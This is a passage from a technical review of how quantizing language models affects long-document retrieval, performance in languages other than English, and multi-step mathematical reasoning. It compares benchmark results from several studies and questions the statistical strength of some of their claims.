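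Losses differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. On RULER, BNB-nf4 lowered the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama by 30.7 points, the 7-billion Qwen by 29.7 and the 32-billion Qwen by 15.7. On ONERULER, it was the best of the five methods for the same 8-billion Llama, but it lowered the 70-billion Llama's score by 59 points, while the similarly sized Qwen gained 0.6. A change in how readily the large Llama reports a missing needle can't explain a loss that size, since neither half of the test is worth more than 50 points.

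That model also accounts for most of the average loss with BNB-nf4. It lost 32 points over all five tests, which contributes 6.4 points to the five-model average of 6.9. It seems to be sensitive to quantization, since the default recipe for 8-bit GPTQ also hurt it noticeably until Mekala and colleagues switched to one that evens out the activations first. The failure still matters in practice because BNB-nf4 is the default 4-bit format in widely used software, and a user who had tested only the 8-billion-parameter model on ONERULER would have expected no trouble.

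### Novels, biographies and stories

Retrieval needs little reasoning, so Mekala and colleagues also used NoCha, which tests models on whole novels. Each of its 723 examples pairs a true claim about a book with a nearly identical false one, and a model gets credit only if it labels both correctly. Guessing would score 25%, and the BF16 models averaged about 30%, so there was little room for quantization to lower the scores. No method differed significantly from BF16.

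The paper reports steeper losses on books longer than 75,000 tokens, including 14 points for the largest Qwen with 4-bit GPTQ. But its regression showed no significant interaction between length and any quantization method. The scores are also low enough that a small shift in bias can move them without any change in understanding. All the models labelled claims "false" more often than "true", and a model that called everything false would get no pairs right. The NoCha results don't settle whether quantization harms reasoning over books.

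A floor effect also distorts the biography test, in which the models wrote biographies of 100 people and software checked each claim against web searches. The 8-bit versions matched BF16, and the 4-bit versions lost 1.3 to 2.1 points. The largest losses in points, up to 3.7, were for the most famous people, about whom the models had learned the most. The order is different in the regression, which measures proportional change because it uses the logarithm of the score. With BNB-nf4, the score fell by about a third for people of medium fame, 17% for the very obscure and 7% for the very famous, but only the drop for people of medium fame was significant.

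Much of the drop came from biographies that contained no checkable claims, which scored zero, rather than from false statements. The 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote such biographies 29% of the time in BF16 and 52% of the time with BNB-nf4.

In the last test, the models wrote short stories that had to satisfy up to 39 conditions, and GPT-4o judged the results. Contrary to the usual order, the 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions met slightly more conditions than BF16, while FP8 scored 1.8 points lower than BF16, a significant loss. Story coherence fell by about 10% for the small Llama and 6.8% for the small Qwen, but did not fall for the largest Qwen. None of the outputs was longer than about 650 tokens, so they provide little evidence about long reasoning.

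### The opposing result from Red Hat

Red Hat published a much more favourable result for quantized models on RULER. The testers came from Neural Magic, a company Red Hat had acquired, and were testing their own quantized versions of Llama 3.1. One of them, Dan Alistarh, is a co-author of GPTQ. In nearly 200,000 evaluations, the 8-billion-parameter model kept 99.2% of its original score on average and the 70-billion-parameter model kept 98.6%. Most formats kept over 99.5% at every length.

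The exception was 4-bit weights at 128,000 tokens, where the two models kept 85% and 88% of their original scores. The testers call results at that length noisy because even the original models scored below 65, but sampling noise is unlikely to explain losses of around 7 to 10 points in both models. If the evaluations were spread evenly over two models, four formats and six lengths, each combination had about 4,000, and the difference between two scores near 60% would have a standard error of about one point.

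The two studies agree that models with 4-bit weights perform considerably worse at 128,000 tokens. They disagree about 64,000, where the regression above implies that 4-bit GPTQ keeps 92%. The files don't explain this, since Mekala and colleagues took their FP8 and 4-bit GPTQ versions of Llama from Neural Magic, but the tasks and models differ. Red Hat averaged over all of RULER, including question answering and counting frequent words, whereas Mekala and colleagues used only its retrieval tasks. Red Hat's post also covers neither Qwen nor BNB-nf4. A user with a well-made 4-bit Llama and documents of moderate length can probably rely on the favourable result, but it doesn't extend to other formats.

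### Why length might matter

Part of the extra loss in long documents can occur without errors building up. A model scores each earlier token by comparing a query vector with that token's key vector. It then exponentiates the scores and divides its attention in proportion. Suppose the needle, the token the model has to find, scores 12 higher than every other token. It gets 95% of the attention in a document of 8,000 tokens, but 56% in one of 128,000, because there are 16 times as many other tokens. If rounding lowers its lead from 12 to 11, the shares fall to 88% and 32%. The same error therefore reduces the needle's share by 7 points in the short document and 24 in the long one. Real models have many attention heads, and the other tokens don't all score alike, but losses from a smaller lead should still be larger in longer documents.

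Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors in position encoding might be another cause, but this is a poor explanation for the gaps in the table. Many models encode a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors through an angle that grows with the position, and rounding errors in these angles might matter more far into a text. BF16, for example, has only eight significant binary digits, so between 65,536 and 131,072 it can represent only every 512th whole number. A program that computed positions in BF16 would give hundreds of neighbouring tokens the same angle. However, the angles aren't weights, so methods that quantize only weights don't change them, and the BF16 originals would have the same errors.

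It is less clear why one large model did so much worse than a small one. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. The experiments rounded only the retrieval heads, the attention heads that fetch information from earlier text, to 4 bits. In small models, later parts of the network made up for much of the damage, but the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 0.41 in an OPT model with 125 million parameters to 0.98 in one with 6.7 billion. The parallel with the 70-billion-parameter Llama is loose, because the largest OPT model tested is about a tenth of its size and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen lost nothing.

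### Quantizing the KV cache

The methods so far compress the weights and sometimes the activations. Developers also quantize the KV cache, often to about 2 bits, because it grows with document length. This harms retrieval more directly, since the cache holds the keys and values that the model searches. *D-Quant* (2026) reports RULER scores for Qwen3-8B with a cache quantized by KIVI, a common 2-bit method.

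| Document length (tokens) | BF16 cache | KIVI cache | Points lost | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 94.7 | 84.2 | 10.4 | 89% |
| 16,000 | 93.3 | 78.4 | 14.9 | 84% |
| 32,000 | 91.3 | 69.4 | 21.9 | 76% |
| 64,000 | 78.8 | 48.3 | 30.5 | 61% |
| 128,000 | 72.1 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 47% |

The loss doubles between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens while the original model still scores above 90, so its own difficulty with longer documents can't fully explain the larger loss. The number of bits doesn't fully explain the loss either, because the paper's proposed method uses about as many bits as KIVI but averaged 86.5 over all lengths, compared with 65.9 for KIVI and 87.3 for BF16.

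An easy test can show none of this kind of damage. *E8 Lattice Key Quantization for Low-Bit KV-Cache Compression* (2026) hid a single fact in texts of up to 16,000 tokens, and five models found it every time with 2-bit caches, including KIVI's. On LongBench-E, which contains question-answering, summary and code tasks, the KIVI cache in the table lost only 2.9 points.

Most cache tests also leave out the error that builds up as a model writes. They process a fixed document and quantize its cache in parallel. When a model writes, it computes each new token from a cache that is already rounded. The new keys and values are therefore slightly wrong before they are rounded themselves, and both errors carry over to later tokens. In *KVarN*, Muller, Bich and colleagues (2026) imitate this by feeding a text through the model in blocks and quantizing the cache after each block. In Qwen3-4B, this procedure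 produced larger errors in the attention output than the fixed-document test did, and the errors grew with the length of the text.

They trace the worst errors to the length of the key vectors. If K is the original key, K′ the rounded one and θ the angle between them, the squared error splits into two parts:

‖K − K′‖² = (‖K‖ − ‖K′‖)² + 2‖K‖‖K′‖(1 − cos θ)

The first part is an error of length and the second an error of direction. If quantization changes a key's length from 10 to 12 but keeps its direction, the squared error of 4 is all in the first part. The change also raises that token's score by a fifth for every query that matches it. A score of 10 becomes 12, which makes the token's weight relative to the others e² ≈ 7.4 times as large after exponentiation. Most of the largest errors were errors of length, and the largest errors had a disproportionate effect. Restoring the worst 5%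 of cache entries to high precision brought the model's output closer to the original than restoring the other 95%.

The method, KVarN, rotates each vector to spread out unusually large values, then rescales the cache by token as well as by channel and stores the extra scales. At about 2.3 bits per number, it recovers much of the accuracy that KIVI loses. When Qwen3-4B had to look up a code in a list of 600 numbered lines, it scored 90% with a 16-bit cache, 74% with KIVI and 85% with KVarN. With only 100 lines, all three scored 98% or more. On MATH-500, where the model writes thousands of tokens, the reasoning version of Phi-4 scored 84.9% with a 16-bit cache, 74.4% with KIVI and 84.8% with KVarN. Qwen3-4B regained less on that test, scoring 82.6% with a 16-bit cache, 77.8% with KIVI and 79.2% with KVarN.

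A damaged cache can also make answers longer. On HumanEval programming problems, Phi-4 with KIVI wrote 4,929 tokens on average instead of 3,015 and solved 75% instead of 89%. Muller and colleagues developed the method they are testing, and each lookup score is based on 100 questions. Their results are evidence that accumulation causes errors, but they did not compare short and long answers to problems of equal difficulty, so the results don't establish how much of the loss in maths comes from accumulation.

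Models that replace part of the cache with a recurrent state have a similar problem, as the STEPQuant results for Qwen showed. In *LinQuant* (2026), the gap between quantized and 16-bit versions of Nemotron-H, a hybrid of this type, widened as the context grew to its full length of 8,192 tokens, especially when the model had to tell several keys apart.

### Losses in other languages

*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024), a study from Cohere, was the first broad study of quantization across languages. It tested four of the company's models in up to 23 languages. The models are old now, but the study used human raters, which few later studies have done. On translated school maths, 4-bit GPTQ lowered the score of the 35-billion-parameter Command R outside English from 49.8% to 43.3%, a relative loss of 13.1%. The loss was 17.3% in Chinese and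 2.2% in English. This result, the study's most striking, did not recur in the 103-billion-parameter Command R+.

| Relative change with 4-bit GPTQ | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| School maths, 35-billion model | −2.2% | −13.1% |
| School maths, 103-billion model | −4.4% | −3.0% |
| Human ratings on harder prompts, 103-billion model | −7.4% | −10.5% |
| Human ratings on easier prompts, 103-billion model | −10.0% | −4.1% |

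In the ratings, native-level speakers saw one answer from the original model and one from the quantized model and chose the better. Marchisio and colleagues conclude that automatic tests severely underestimate the damage, because the average loss in Japanese was 1.7% on automatic tests and 16.0% in the ratings. But the two percentages measure different things. A 16% loss in the ratings means that the quantized model won 42% of comparisons instead of the 50% expected if the models were equally good, not that its answers were 16% worse. With 150 prompts for each language, that result is about two standard errors from a tie.

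The harder prompts show a loss that is unlikely to be due to chance when pooled over the four other languages, so people noticed damage that the benchmarks mostly missed. They also noticed it in English, which did slightly worse than the other languages when averaged over the two sets of prompts.

More recent tests on smaller models found larger differences between languages. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) compared the small Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models in BF16 and BNB-nf4, with their reasoning modes off. The main test was a translated exam with ten options per question. The table shows how much of its score above the 10% guessing level each model kept after quantization. A dash means the original model was already at or near that level.

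| Model | English | Chinese | Russian | Japanese | Arabic | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 90% | 100% | 84% | 87% | 97% | 89% | 79% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 92% | 91% | 88% | 88% | 70% | 92% | 82% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 87% | 76% | 0% | 70% | 70% | – | – |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 93% | 103% | 92% | 94% | – | 65% |

Performance in Swahili degraded badly wherever the test could measure it. The same is probably true of Yoruba, but only the larger Gemma scored well above chance in that language, and it kept 63% of its measured ability. No ranking of the remaining languages holds for all four models. The larger Gemma lost far more in Arabic than the smaller one, and the smallest Qwen lost all of its measured ability in Russian while the next size up lost none.

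Some of the lowest scores are too low to be explained by a lack of knowledge alone. Before any quantization, Qwen 3.5 4B scored 61.2% in Russian but 3.6% in Hindi, where guessing would have scored about 10%. Soualhi found from the logs that quantized models with such scores were not answering with an option letter, and calls this a collapse of the model's representations. The models could equally be failing to follow the answer format, a kind of failure that Wang and Bagci measured in English.

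*The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) tested five models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 55 language pairs. The larger models still translated most pairs well at low precision. Models under 10 billion parameters degraded clearly, most of all in languages with little training data, and some could no longer translate certain Indic languages into English at all. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026) found that quantizing models under 4 billion parameters to 3 bits raised perplexity two to four times as much in other languages as in English.

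Borgersen and Goodwin (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*. They quantized Llama 3.3 70B to roughly 4, 3 and 2 bits with llama.cpp, using calibration text in English, Norwegian or Malayalam, and tested every version on the same questions in English and Norwegian. The language of the calibration text made no significant difference.

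The significance tests compare versions made with different calibration texts. Supporting the word "disproportionately" in the title would require comparing the loss in Norwegian with the loss in English, which the tests do not do. The result is still useful for the question of calibration. It also fits the pattern that large models lose little in any language, though Norwegian is close to English and uses the same script.

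### Training data, script and calibration text

The simplest explanation for the differences is that models learn a language less firmly when their training data contains less of it. Marchisio and colleagues compared losses in nine languages with the amount of text each has in mC4, a large public web collection, because Cohere doesn't publish its training mixture. In Command R+, the amount of text explained 24% of the variation in losses at 8 bits and 63% at 4 bits with the crudest method. They also found that languages in non-Latin scripts lost 1.9% on average, compared with 0.7% for languages in Latin script.

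The effects of script and amount of training data are hard to separate, because the three languages with the least training text (Korean, Chinese and Arabic) all use non-Latin scripts. Italian and Japanese allow a rough comparison, since each has about 160 GB of text. At 4 bits, Command R+ lost 1.2% in Italian and 1.4% in Japanese, which suggests that the amount of training data matters more. Command R lost 0.1% in Italian and 2.3% in Japanese, which suggests that script matters more.

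Other studies give less support to the idea that a language's script predicts its losses. Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet, was among the most fragile languages in the small models. On ONERULER, 4-bit GPTQ lowered accuracy slightly more for non-Latin scripts, while BNB-nf4 lowered it more for Latin scripts. The amount of training data didn't predict the ONERULER losses well either. With BNB-nf4, accuracy on long documents fell by 14 points in well-resourced languages other than English and 8.4 points in poorly resourced ones, compared with 2.1 to 4.6 points in English across the three 4-bit methods. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama's collapse alone lowers the five-model average by nearly 12 points, so these group averages mostly reflect one model's results.

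Baseline accuracy also differs between language groups. The regression for ONERULER estimates that the BF16 models are about 91% accurate in English and 65% in the low-resource languages. BNB-nf4 reduced the odds of a right answer by 24% in English and 32% in the low-resource languages, but the difference between these reductions wasn't significant. The 8-bit methods changed accuracy by no more than 2 points in any language group.

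Of the explanations for losses in other languages, English calibration data is the easiest for developers to act on, but the evidence for it is weak. Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026), in *Calibrating Beyond English*, quantized Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to 4 bits with eight calibration sets of equal size that differed only in language. Mixed-language sets lowered perplexity over ten languages, by up to 3.52 points with GPTQ on Llama. With AWQ on Llama, perplexity fell only from 14.88 to 14.64. AWQ protects the channels with the largest inputs, which were the same whatever the language. Calibrating with text in the test language helped that language most, and isiXhosa text also helped the related Sotho and Zulu.

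Calibrating on a mix of languages hardly improved task accuracy. With GPTQ on Llama, the best mixed set scored 0.9 points above English on a story-completion test and 1.6 points above it on Global-MMLU, where each score has a standard error of about 1.1. Calibrating only on Swahili lowered the Global-MMLU average by 4.6 points. Multilingual calibration text is therefore an easy precaution, but English text can't be the main cause of uneven losses across languages. Soualhi chose BNB-nf4 because it needs no calibration data, and still found large differences between languages. In Wen and colleagues' pruning experiment, multilingual calibration was also only a partial remedy.

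### Translation into an English-centred core

A more speculative explanation relies on some researchers' view that a model converts a question in another language into something close to English, reasons in that form and converts the answer back. If the conversion depends on a few unusually large weights, rounding might break it while leaving the model's knowledge intact. Soualhi offers this as a hypothesis for results on Global PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense with two options per question. Qwen 3.5 4B lost 11.65 points on questions translated into Swahili but only 1 point on questions written in Swahili by native speakers.

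The contrast is weaker than it looks. Judging by the published percentages, there were 103 translated questions, so the loss is 12 answers, which is less than two standard errors from no change. The models' answers also involved some randomness, and the two sets contain different questions. The pattern doesn't hold in Yoruba, where the same model lost 8 points on native questions. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen fell from 54% to 40% on them, though it started close to the 50% expected from guessing.

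Borgersen and Goodwin doubt that conversion to English fully explains how models handle other languages, because in their experience models translate a language much better than they follow instructions in it. If models did all their reasoning in English, the two skills should be about equal. Their own results neither confirm nor refute the idea.

Thomas added a small correction for each language to 3-bit versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, enlarging the model by 0.12% per language. In languages with non-Latin scripts, this removed 70 to 83% of the perplexity that rounding had added. In languages unlike English, it beat a shared correction of the same size by 3 to 9 points, so part of the damage is specific to each language. But the correction recovered only 17 to 28% of the lost accuracy on Global-MMLU. Thomas attributes the difference to where the errors arise. In Llama they start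 in the early layers and spread through later ones, where a local correction can't undo them, while in Qwen they arise late.

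## Tests of multi-step reasoning

Before they answer, reasoning models write a chain of thought thousands of tokens long, in which they try an approach, check it and sometimes start again. This gives small errors many chances to accumulate. Tests of these models give fairly consistent estimates of the damage from quantization. The loss is often small with 4-bit weights but grows fast below 4 bits, and it is largest for small models and hard problems. It is less clear what goes wrong in the chain of thought. The compressed model may no longer be able to solve the problem, or it may solve it and then fail to stop.

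### Easy and hard problems

In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), Liu, Sun and colleagues tested seven reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made six of them by training existing Qwen and Llama models on text that its much larger R1 model had written. The seventh, QwQ-32B from the Qwen team, learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Three of the tests, in order of increasing difficulty, were GSM8K (school maths), MATH-500 (competition maths) and 120 problems from AIME, a US exam for strong secondary-school students. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a guess is almost never right.

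The table shows how many points two of the models lost when their weights, activations and KV cache were all stored in 4 bits (W4A4KV4). Before quantization, both solved about 60% of the AIME problems and 94 to 96% of the others. FlatQuant and QuaRot even out extreme values by transforming the numbers before rounding them. MXFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format in which 32 neighbouring numbers share a scale.

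| Model and method | AIME | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, FlatQuant | 4.17 | 1.40 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 32B, QuaRot | 10.84 | 2.20 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 32B, MXFP4 | 25.84 | 3.20 | 1.06 |
| Llama 70B, FlatQuant | 8.34 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Llama 70B, QuaRot | 51.67 | 24.40 | 7.96 |
| Llama 70B, MXFP4 | 52.50 | 29.60 | 4.55 |

The 4.17 points in the top row amount to only five AIME problems, which could be chance because the models chose their tokens partly at random. The order is more convincing because it is the same in every row. The quantization method also matters. The same 70-billion-parameter model at the same nominal precision lost 8 points on AIME with one method and 52 with another.

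The contrast between AIME and MATH-500 is partly a ceiling effect. MXFP4 multiplied the 32-billion-parameter model's wrong answers by 1.7 on AIME, 1.9 on MATH-500 and 1.2 on GSM8K. By that measure, the model degraded about as much on MATH-500 as on AIME, and clearly less only on GSM8K's school maths.

Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Meets Reasoning*, found a similar order in ordinary chat models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over two 4-bit methods and one 8-bit method, the models lost 7% of their score on GSM8K and 15% on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes. The AIME results are weak evidence because the unquantized models solved only 0 to 11% of the 90 problems. For example, the 89% relative loss for Llama-3.1-8B with AWQ is a fall from nine correct answers to one.

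They also ran Qwen2.5 models on other kinds of test. With 4-bit weights, the average relative loss was 4% on HellaSwag (commonsense), 5% on IFEval (instruction following), 13% on GSM8K and 30% on MATH. IFEval requires written answers, as the maths tests do, so answer format, which distorted the UniComp comparison, cannot fully explain the larger losses on maths.

### Bits, size and model family

The next table shows how many points Liu and colleagues' models lost with only their weights quantized, averaged over the three maths tests, GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) and LiveCodeBench (competitive programming). Negative numbers are gains.

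| Model | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit | AWQ, 3-bit | GPTQ, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.4 | 2.1 | 16.6 | 10.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 1.1 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Llama 8B | 3.4 | 1.6 | 13.4 | 27.0 |
| Llama 70B | 2.6 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 9.3 |

Liu and colleagues describe 4-bit weights as nearly lossless, meaning a drop of at most 1%. Only two of the twelve 4-bit results in the table meet that standard, though most of the others are close. Going from 4 bits to 3 makes the loss several times larger in nearly every row. Larger models lose less within each family, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost more than a Qwen model a fifth of its size. A larger model is also the better use of memory. At 3 bits, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen takes up about as much space as the 7-billion one in 16 bits, and it scored about 17 points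 higher on LiveCodeBench.

Smaller models lose much more of their scores. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters kept 61% of its GSM8K score and 30% of its MATH score after 4-bit GPTQ. The 3-billion version kept 98% and 87%, and the 7-billion version kept 98% and 96%. Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, dropped only from 66.9% to 65.9% on MATH.

Part of the accuracy lost at 3 bits is due to the choice of calibration text. When Liu and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on Wikipedia articles, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. Calibrating on maths solutions written by reasoning models raised this to 71.6%. AWQ gained less, from 54.4% to 60.2%. UniComp found little benefit from changing the calibration text at 4 bits, where less accuracy had been lost.

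Liu and colleagues also conclude that models trained with reinforcement learning tolerate quantization less well than distilled ones. They compared QwQ-32B with the distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the result depended on the quantization method. With 3-bit AWQ, QwQ lost 15 points on AIME and the distilled model lost 10. With 3-bit GPTQ, QwQ lost 0.8 points and the distilled model lost 4.2. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) later tested QwQ with 3-bit GPTQ in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* and found a loss of 12.3 points. Because results for the same model differ this much under similar settings, the question remains open, and any single AIME score is weak evidence.

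*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3-30B, which uses only part of its weights for each token. With 4-bit weights, its average score on six reasoning tests ranged from 0.7 points below the original model's to 2.5 points above. At 3 bits it lost 0.1 points with GPTQ, 6.4 with AWQ and 10.4 with HQQ, a method that needs no calibration text. Each test used at most 100 questions, and AIME only 30, so only the AWQ and HQQ losses are clearly real. None of the 2026 tests covers a model with more than 32 billion parameters, so any claim about how low precision affects reasoning in the largest open models, which have a trillion or more, is an extrapolation.

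### Right answers that the model abandons

To find out why quantized models fail, Lotfi and colleagues classified the causes of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's wrong answers on MATH-500. GPT-5 did most of the classification, after the researchers adjusted its instructions until it agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. One category, overthinking, covers solutions in which the model reached the right answer but then doubted it or tried another approach, and did not commit to the right answer.

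| Version | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Wrong answers | Wrong through overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 85.6% | 5,200 | 72 | 19 |
| GPTQ, 3-bit | 71.6% | 6,800 | 142 | 39 |
| FlatQuant, W4A4KV4 | 66.4% | 8,000 | 168 | 64 |
| AWQ, 3-bit | 47.0% | 23,400 | 265 | 139 |

With 3-bit AWQ, the chain of thought became 4.5 times as long and accuracy nearly halved. In 139 of the 265 failures, the model reached the right answer but then abandoned it. Quantization added 193 failures, and 120 of those were of this kind.

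In the GPTQ version, overthinking caused 27% of failures, almost the same share as in the unquantized model (26%), so GPTQ seems to have increased every kind of error together. Abandoned answers were the main problem for one method at 3 bits on a very small model. Even there the count may be somewhat high, because a chain of thought four times as long has more chances to include the right answer without the model having established it.

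Lotfi and colleagues then ran the original model and the AWQ version on the same text and used KL divergence to compare their probabilities for each next token. The probabilities differed most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least at mathematical symbols and formatting. The divergence also rose with the original model's uncertainty (rank correlation 0.92), as expected from the margin argument. The token after "3 × 4 =" is nearly certain, while "So", "Wait" and "Therefore" may all be reasonable at the end of a step.

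Quantization lengthens reasoning less in larger models. Lian and colleagues found that 3-bit AWQ lengthened chains of thought by an average of 276% in Qwen3-4B and 33% in Qwen3-30B. On a set of basic programming problems, the smaller model's reasoning grew from about 4,700 tokens to 49,600. At 4 bits, AWQ and GPTQ lengthened the reasoning by 4 to 14%. Even that increase can cancel the gain in speed. Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds to finish one test in 16 bits and 292 seconds in 4 bits, although the 4-bit version produces each token faster.

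### Bad steering or lost ability

Discouraging hesitation should repair the model if hesitation were the only problem. Without further training, Lotfi and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from the raw scores of 50 words that signal doubt or a change of direction. Subtracting 2, for example, divides the odds of such a word by about 7.4.

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 3-bit AWQ, the penalty raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.0% to 61.2% and cut the average length from 23,400 tokens to 12,900. Penalizing 50 random tokens had almost no effect, and penalizing the mathematical and formatting tokens made the reasoning longer and less accurate. Raising the scores of the hesitation words instead of lowering them made chains up to 445% longer and accuracy up to 34% lower. So these words control how long the model reasons, and some of its failures come from using them badly.

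The penalty recovered 14.2 of the 38.6 points lost to quantization, so most of the loss has another cause. Failures through overthinking dropped from 139 to 58, but all other failures rose from 126 to 136, so some solutions that no longer failed through overthinking failed in a different way. The 14.2 points are also a favourable estimate, because Lotfi and colleagues report results for the best penalty strength in each configuration. The penalty also raised the unquantized model's scores, by 2.1 points on average over five tests.

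Larger models lose less accuracy. With 3-bit AWQ, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen lost only 4.0 points on average, and its reasoning became about a seventh longer. The loss was larger on harder problems, at 8.9 points on AIME, 1.6 on MATH-500 and 1.1 on GSM8K. The penalty raised its accuracy by 0.6 points, which is within noise.

Li and colleagues looked for the first wrong step in 9,908 failed solutions, using five language models as judges and people to settle disagreements. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first wrong step was an arithmetic or algebra error in 14% of the unquantized model's failures and in 26% of the failures that appeared only after 4-bit AWQ quantization. In one example, the model had to find the value of c that gives a circle a radius of 1. The quantized version completed the squares correctly, but then set c − 34 equal to 1 instead of 34 − c, and answered 35 instead of 33.

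These findings can be consistent with the stability of mathematical tokens in Lotfi and colleagues' test. A single wrong sign can ruin a solution, so even a tiny rate of change in mathematical tokens can cause many failures, particularly in chat models that seldom check their work. The doubling of slips is also weaker evidence than it looks. The unquantized model's failures include every problem it found too hard, while the quantized model's failures come only from problems the original could solve, where a careless slip is a more likely cause. Misunderstanding the problem was still the most common first error after quantization.

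### Longer reasoning and more attempts

A quantized model runs faster, so a user could use the saved time for more reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested whether this helps by cutting chains of thought short or by adding "wait" whenever a model was about to finish. Longer reasoning generally improved the quantized models, but less than it improved the originals, and too much of it lowered accuracy. Liu and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate along the chain, though the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

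In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models of 1.5 and 8 billion parameters that had been trained to reason for a requested number of tokens. The 4-bit versions scored far below the originals at every length from 512 to 3,600 tokens. An 8-bit version of the smaller model did better. It ran about 60% faster than the original and, by writing twice as many tokens, matched its score in roughly the same time. But the original solved only about one AIME problem in eight at 2,048 tokens, so this comparison could not show a large loss.

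A test can also let the model try each problem several times. *CodeQuant2* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports AIME scores for one attempt and for eight, counting a problem as solved if any of the eight answers is right. Its method stores each weight as an index into a small set of learned values. The table shows Qwen3-4B's scores on the 30 problems of the 2026 exam, with weights and activations in about 4 bits.

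| Version | One attempt | Any of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 70.8% | 86.7% |
| CodeQuant2 | 61.3% | 80.0% |
| CodeQuant (its predecessor) | 36.7% | 66.7% |
| SqueezeLLM | 15.8% | 20.0% |
| QuaRot | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Extra attempts recovered much of the lost score for the moderately damaged versions but almost none for the badly damaged ones. CodeQuant kept 52% of the original model's score with one attempt and 77% with eight, while SqueezeLLM kept 22% with one and 23% with eight.

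Even the best version didn't catch up. If it had a 61.3% chance of solving each problem, eight attempts would solve 99.9% of them. It solved 80%, so it could do most problems fairly reliably and almost never solved the rest. Eight attempts also take more than three times as long as one attempt by the original, even though CodeQuant2 runs about 2.4 times as fast as the 16-bit models. Someone still has to pick out the right answer, which is easy for a program with automatic tests but much harder for a problem whose answer nobody knows.

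### Retraining at low precision

Further training recovers more of the lost accuracy than either a penalty or extra attempts. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to reason with its weights already quantized to 4 bits, its activations to 16 bits and its KV cache to 8 bits. On tests that include AIME and MATH-500, its scores were on average within about 2% of those of the same model trained at full precision.

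Li and colleagues needed much less training. They cut each of the quantized models' failed solutions at its first wrong step and had larger models complete it correctly. Training on as few as 332 of these examples, which took a few minutes on one graphics processor, raised the 4-bit AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B from 29.6% to 36.8% on MATH-500. The full-precision model scored 32.4% without the extra training, so the comparison doesn't show that the original ability was fully restored. Qwen2.5-0.5B did not recover on GSM8K, where it scored 43.0% at full precision, 27.9% after quantization and 26.4% after the extra training.

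Quantizing a model to 2 bits by plain rounding destroys its reasoning, and restoring it takes a different kind of training. Earlier methods trained the quantized model on fixed texts, so it had no practice in continuing from its own mistakes. In *Right On Q*, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) have the quantized model write its own solutions and train it to match the probabilities that the 16-bit original gives at each token. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B, with their method labelled OnQ. HumanEval+ tests whether a model can write short programs.

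| Test | 16 bits | GPTQ, 3-bit | GPTQ, 2-bit | OnQ, 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.7 | 94.9 | 1.3 | 93.5 |
| MATH-500 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 1.5 | 90.6 |
| HumanEval+ | 88.2 | 87.0 | 0.0 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 73.6 | 63.4 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| AIME (2024 to 2026) | 71.9 | 57.4 | 0.0 | 44.1 |

Models quantized to 3 bits lost almost nothing on MATH-500 but 14 points on AIME. At 2 bits, 300 steps of training restored nearly all of the school maths score and 61% of the AIME score. The best competing method reached 28.2% on AIME. A user who tested only GSM8K would find a 2-bit model within about two points of the original and miss the larger loss on AIME.

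The recovery doesn't prove that the ability survived in the rounded weights, because training updates a full-precision copy of the weights and learns from the original model, and either could restore what rounding removed. The difference between steering and ability is clearest in the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. After its initial conversion to 2 bits, repeated tokens made up 21% of its text beyond the first 8,000 tokens. A hundred training steps cut repetition to about 1%, but at the end of training the model solved 10.4% of the AIME problems, compared with 41.9% before quantization.

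## Distilled models compared with their teachers

A distilled student's lost abilities are harder to explain than those of a quantized or pruned model, because the student also differs from its teacher in design and training. Ning and colleagues left distillation out of ACE-Compression for this reason. If a student knows fewer facts than its teacher, it may be too small to store the missing facts, may never have seen them in training, or may have learned them and lost them later.

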